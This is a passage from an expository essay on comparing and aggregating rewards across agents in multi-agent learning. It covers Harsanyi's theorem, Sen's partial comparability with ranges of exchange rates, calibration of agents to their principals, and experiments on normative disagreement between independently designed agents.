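The reasoning is short when applied to returns. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that give every agent the same expected return are equally good for the group. The group's value W therefore depends only on the expected returns. Mixing two lotteries averages the expected returns, and by expected utility theory it also averages W. A function with this property must be linear:

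W = aJ_A + bJ_B + c

Strong Pareto makes a and b positive, and k is b/a.

Someone who prefers the minimum has to reject one of the assumptions. If they apply it to expected returns, the minimum is 2 for x and 1 for z, but 4.5 for a fair coin toss between them. Expected utility theory doesn't allow a toss to be better than both of its outcomes. If they instead average the minimum over the outcomes, the toss scores only 1.5, less than a policy that gives (3, 3) for certain, although both agents prefer the toss. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to give up the Pareto condition for lotteries.

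The theorem doesn't determine a and b. If a designer considers x and y equally good, k must be 4/3, but that value follows from the designer's ranking and adds no information about the agents. The value of k also mixes two considerations. A designer might set k = 2 because a point of return does B's owner twice as much good as it does A's owner, or simply because the designer cares more about B's owner.

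In his 1991 chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, John Weymark accordingly calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian". Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this criticism. Ranking lotteries separately for each person provides no standard for comparing one person with another. Harsanyi wrote the result as an unweighted sum, which requires choosing units that absorb the weights.

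The better-known part of the dispute concerns each person separately. Expected utility theory assigns numbers to outcomes so that ranking gambles by their average number reproduces a person's own ranking. Sen and Weymark object that these numbers need not measure well-being. Suppose the well-being of B's owner is the square root of B's return. Then going from x to y does the owner twice as much good as going from y to z, although the increase in return is only 1.5 times as large.

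In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that one reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that was missing from the objection, but he doesn't accept the reply as an adequate normative answer. Greaves argues instead that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to adopt one and the disagreement is largely about words.

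This matters little for a program that simply maximizes its expected return, and more for one that acts for a person. But even if Greaves is right, the argument fixes the scale only within one life, and the designer still has to find k.

### Scales calibrated to the agents' principals

When agents act for people, the people can supply the missing comparison. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give each agent and its human principal separate payoff functions over the same outcomes. To compare the two functions, the paper subtracts a constant from each and divides by a measure of its overall size. The alignment score is 1 minus half the distance between the normalized functions, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

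Because this procedure removes the units, even a perfect score contains no information about k. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. In the best outcomes, the cars take different roads, and the average payoff is 4 whichever car takes the motorway. Multiplying the second car's payoffs by ten doesn't change its preferences or its alignment score, but the average becomes 31 if the second car takes the motorway and 13 if the first car does.

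Sourbut and colleagues judge outcomes by the average of the principals' payoffs instead of the agents'. They require an individual measure, such as alignment, to stay the same under any rescaling that preserves that individual's preferences, but a collective measure only has to stay the same under changes that preserve the collective ranking. The principals' payoffs therefore need a common unit of their own.

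Money is one candidate for the common unit. Suppose A's return is 4 points higher under x than under y, and A's principal would pay 8 dollars to have x instead of y. B's return is 3 points higher under y, and B's principal would pay 9 dollars to have y instead of x. A point is then worth 2 dollars to A's principal and 3 dollars to B's, so k is 1.5 and y has the higher total.

The third policy provides a check, since B's principal should be willing to pay 6 dollars to have z instead of y. If the principal would actually pay 20, B's reward doesn't track the principal's valuation, and no single k can correct it. The designer would then have to sum the principals' valuations directly.

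Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. If B's principal is poor, 9 dollars may be a large sacrifice, and k should arguably be higher than 1.5. Another unit, such as hours of the principals' time, might give a k of 2.2. Calibration is therefore more likely to produce a range of exchange rates than a single number.

### Ranking with a range of exchange rates

A range of possible conversion rates between people's units of welfare can be enough to compare total gains and losses. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, full comparability of welfare between people and none. Because many everyday judgments fit neither, Sen developed a continuum of assumptions between them. (Sen (1972), *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability*, is a one-page correction.) Sen's Nobel lecture illustrates the idea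 with the burning of Rome. We can easily accept that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans lost, without knowing exactly how to compare Nero's utility with anyone else's.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's model as a weighted sum whose weights are unknown but lie in a known convex cone. With two agents, the cone amounts to an interval of exchange rates. One joint policy ranks above another if it has the higher A + kB for every exchange rate k in the interval. The difference between the two policies' sums is linear in k, so the designer only needs to check the two ends of the interval.

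Suppose the designer knows only that k lies between 1.4 and 2.4:

| Joint policy | A + 1.4B | A + 2.4B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 12.8 | 14.8 |
| y | **13.0** | **18.0** |
| z | 10.8 | 17.8 |

Policy y has the highest weighted sum at both ends of the range of k, and therefore everywhere in between. No lottery can do better, because its weighted sum is an average of the sums in the table. Policies x and z remain unranked against each other, since their order reverses at k = 9/5, but that doesn't matter to someone who only has to choose one policy.

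A less convenient range for k settles fewer comparisons. If k lies between 1 and 2, the choice between x and y is unsettled, because x is better at the lower end and y at the upper end. The designer can still discard z, which is worse than y throughout the range. If k could be any positive number, only the Pareto comparisons would remain. Fixing k at a single value gives the complete ranking of a weighted sum.

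The method extends to more agents. If the designer measures everything in A's units and has a separate range for each other agent's exchange rate, the designer need not check every combination of rates. One policy ranks above another if its total advantage is still positive when each agent's gain counts at the lowest rate in its range and each loss at the highest. Pivato points out that crude comparisons of this kind settle many public questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

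A designer could also treat k as unknown and average over its possible values. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that social choice is usually a matter of guessing what each option would be like for each person, and that the guesses should be as well informed as possible. Unlike requiring every exchange rate to agree, averaging always gives an answer.

However, if the designer averages k directly, the winner can depend on which agent's unit is held fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 6. The average is 3.5, so z wins. If the designer instead measures welfare in B's units, a point of A's return is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1/6, with an average of 7/12. That corresponds to a k of about 1.7, so y wins, even though the designer's beliefs are the same. Estimating both agents' gains in some third unit avoids the problem, but then the designer needs an outside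 unit again. Sen's method gives the same answer in A's units and B's, though here it leaves all three policies unranked.

### Reporting the range in an experiment

Partial comparability suggests a simple way to report results when agents have different rewards. Instead of publishing only a total, researchers could:

1. Give each agent's average return under every training method.
2. Give the exchange rate at which each pair of methods changes places.
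3. State which rates they consider reasonable and why, preferably before seeing the results.
4. Say which pairs those rates leave unranked.

For the running example, the second item would be 4/3 for x and y, 9/5 for x and z, and 5/2 for y and z. Readers who reject the published range could then apply their own. This makes Hall and colleagues' advice to publish the comparability class and the parameters more specific.

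The returns are only estimates. Suppose the experiment measured A's loss from x to y as 4 and B's gain as 3, each with a margin of error of 1. The exchange rate at which the ranking of x and y reverses could then be anywhere from 3/4 to 5/2, so a k between 1.4 and 2.4 would no longer be enough to prefer y. With only a few training runs, this measurement error may create more doubt than the comparison between agents. The researchers should therefore compute a confidence interval for the difference in A + kB between x and y at both ends of their range for k.

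The relevant range is different for other welfare functions. With the original units, y still has the highest minimum as long as B's zero moves by less than 4 points in either direction. A paper that reports Nash welfare could state, next to its reference point, how large a shift in an agent's returns would change the choice.

### When designers choose separately

So far a single designer has chosen k and the welfare function. Stastny and colleagues show experimentally what can happen when several designers choose for themselves. They call the problem normative disagreement, meaning that the designers have different principles for selecting among outcomes that would benefit everyone.

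Most of the experiments use a version of tit-for-tat. The agent learns one policy that maximizes a given welfare function and another that punishes its partner, and switches to punishment when the partner seems to defect. Some agents maximize the sum of returns, while others maximize that sum minus a penalty for inequality between the players' running totals of reward.

In one of the games, two players move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin maximizes the sum but benefits one player more. Under the second welfare function, the other player sometimes gets to take a disagreement coin.

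The table shows how well independently trained agents did together. A score of 1 means the result was the best possible by at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. The agents labelled "either" could switch between the functions.

| First player's welfare function | Partner: sum | Partner: sum with penalty | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | **0.12** | 0.69 |
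| Sum with penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Stastny and colleagues found that agents sometimes punished a partner for trying to follow a different impartial welfare function, mistaking this for defection. Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mixed pairings. Which player follows which function probably matters because always taking the cooperation coin leaves only one of the players behind. Cooperation would then break down when the player who is behind expects compensation and the other sees no reason for it.

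Disagreement also arose when nobody had specified a welfare function. This happened with LOLA, another algorithm, which accounts for how an agent's partner will learn. LOLA agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But in a repeated version of the concert game, agents from different pairs often failed to meet, because some pairs had learned to go to Bach and others to Stravinsky.

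These games are small and deliberately simple. In the concert game, Stastny and colleagues discarded agents that were trained on the sum but learned the egalitarian outcome, which makes the contrast cleaner. In the coin game with LOLA, they also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. All the agents knew each other's reward functions exactly, whereas real companies may have reasons to hide theirs.

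The flexible agents in the table first check whether a partner is following another welfare function on their list. If so, they choose again from the list, and they punish only what still looks like defection. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common. But a partner that accepts fewer functions can exploit them. An agent that accepts either function ends up following the penalized sum whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so each designer has a reason to keep the list short.

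Designers who agree on the welfare function can still fail to coordinate if they use different exchange rates. In the concert game, Bach has the higher weighted sum when k is below 2, and Stravinsky when k is above 2. If one designer uses 1.5 and the other 2.5, each agent goes to a different concert and both get nothing. By analogy with the flexible agents, each designer could accept a range of rates. With ranges of 1 to 2.2 and 2.1 to 3, the agents could settle on a rate between 2.1 and 2.2 and meet at Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues didn't test this, and it would be open to the same exploitation, because the second player's designer could insist on a high k.

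Sourbut and colleagues later studied the same setup, in which each principal delegates to a separate agent. They prove that even if every agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and plays a best response, a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals' welfare arbitrarily far below the best achievable level. Calibrating each agent to its own principal therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the principals as a group.
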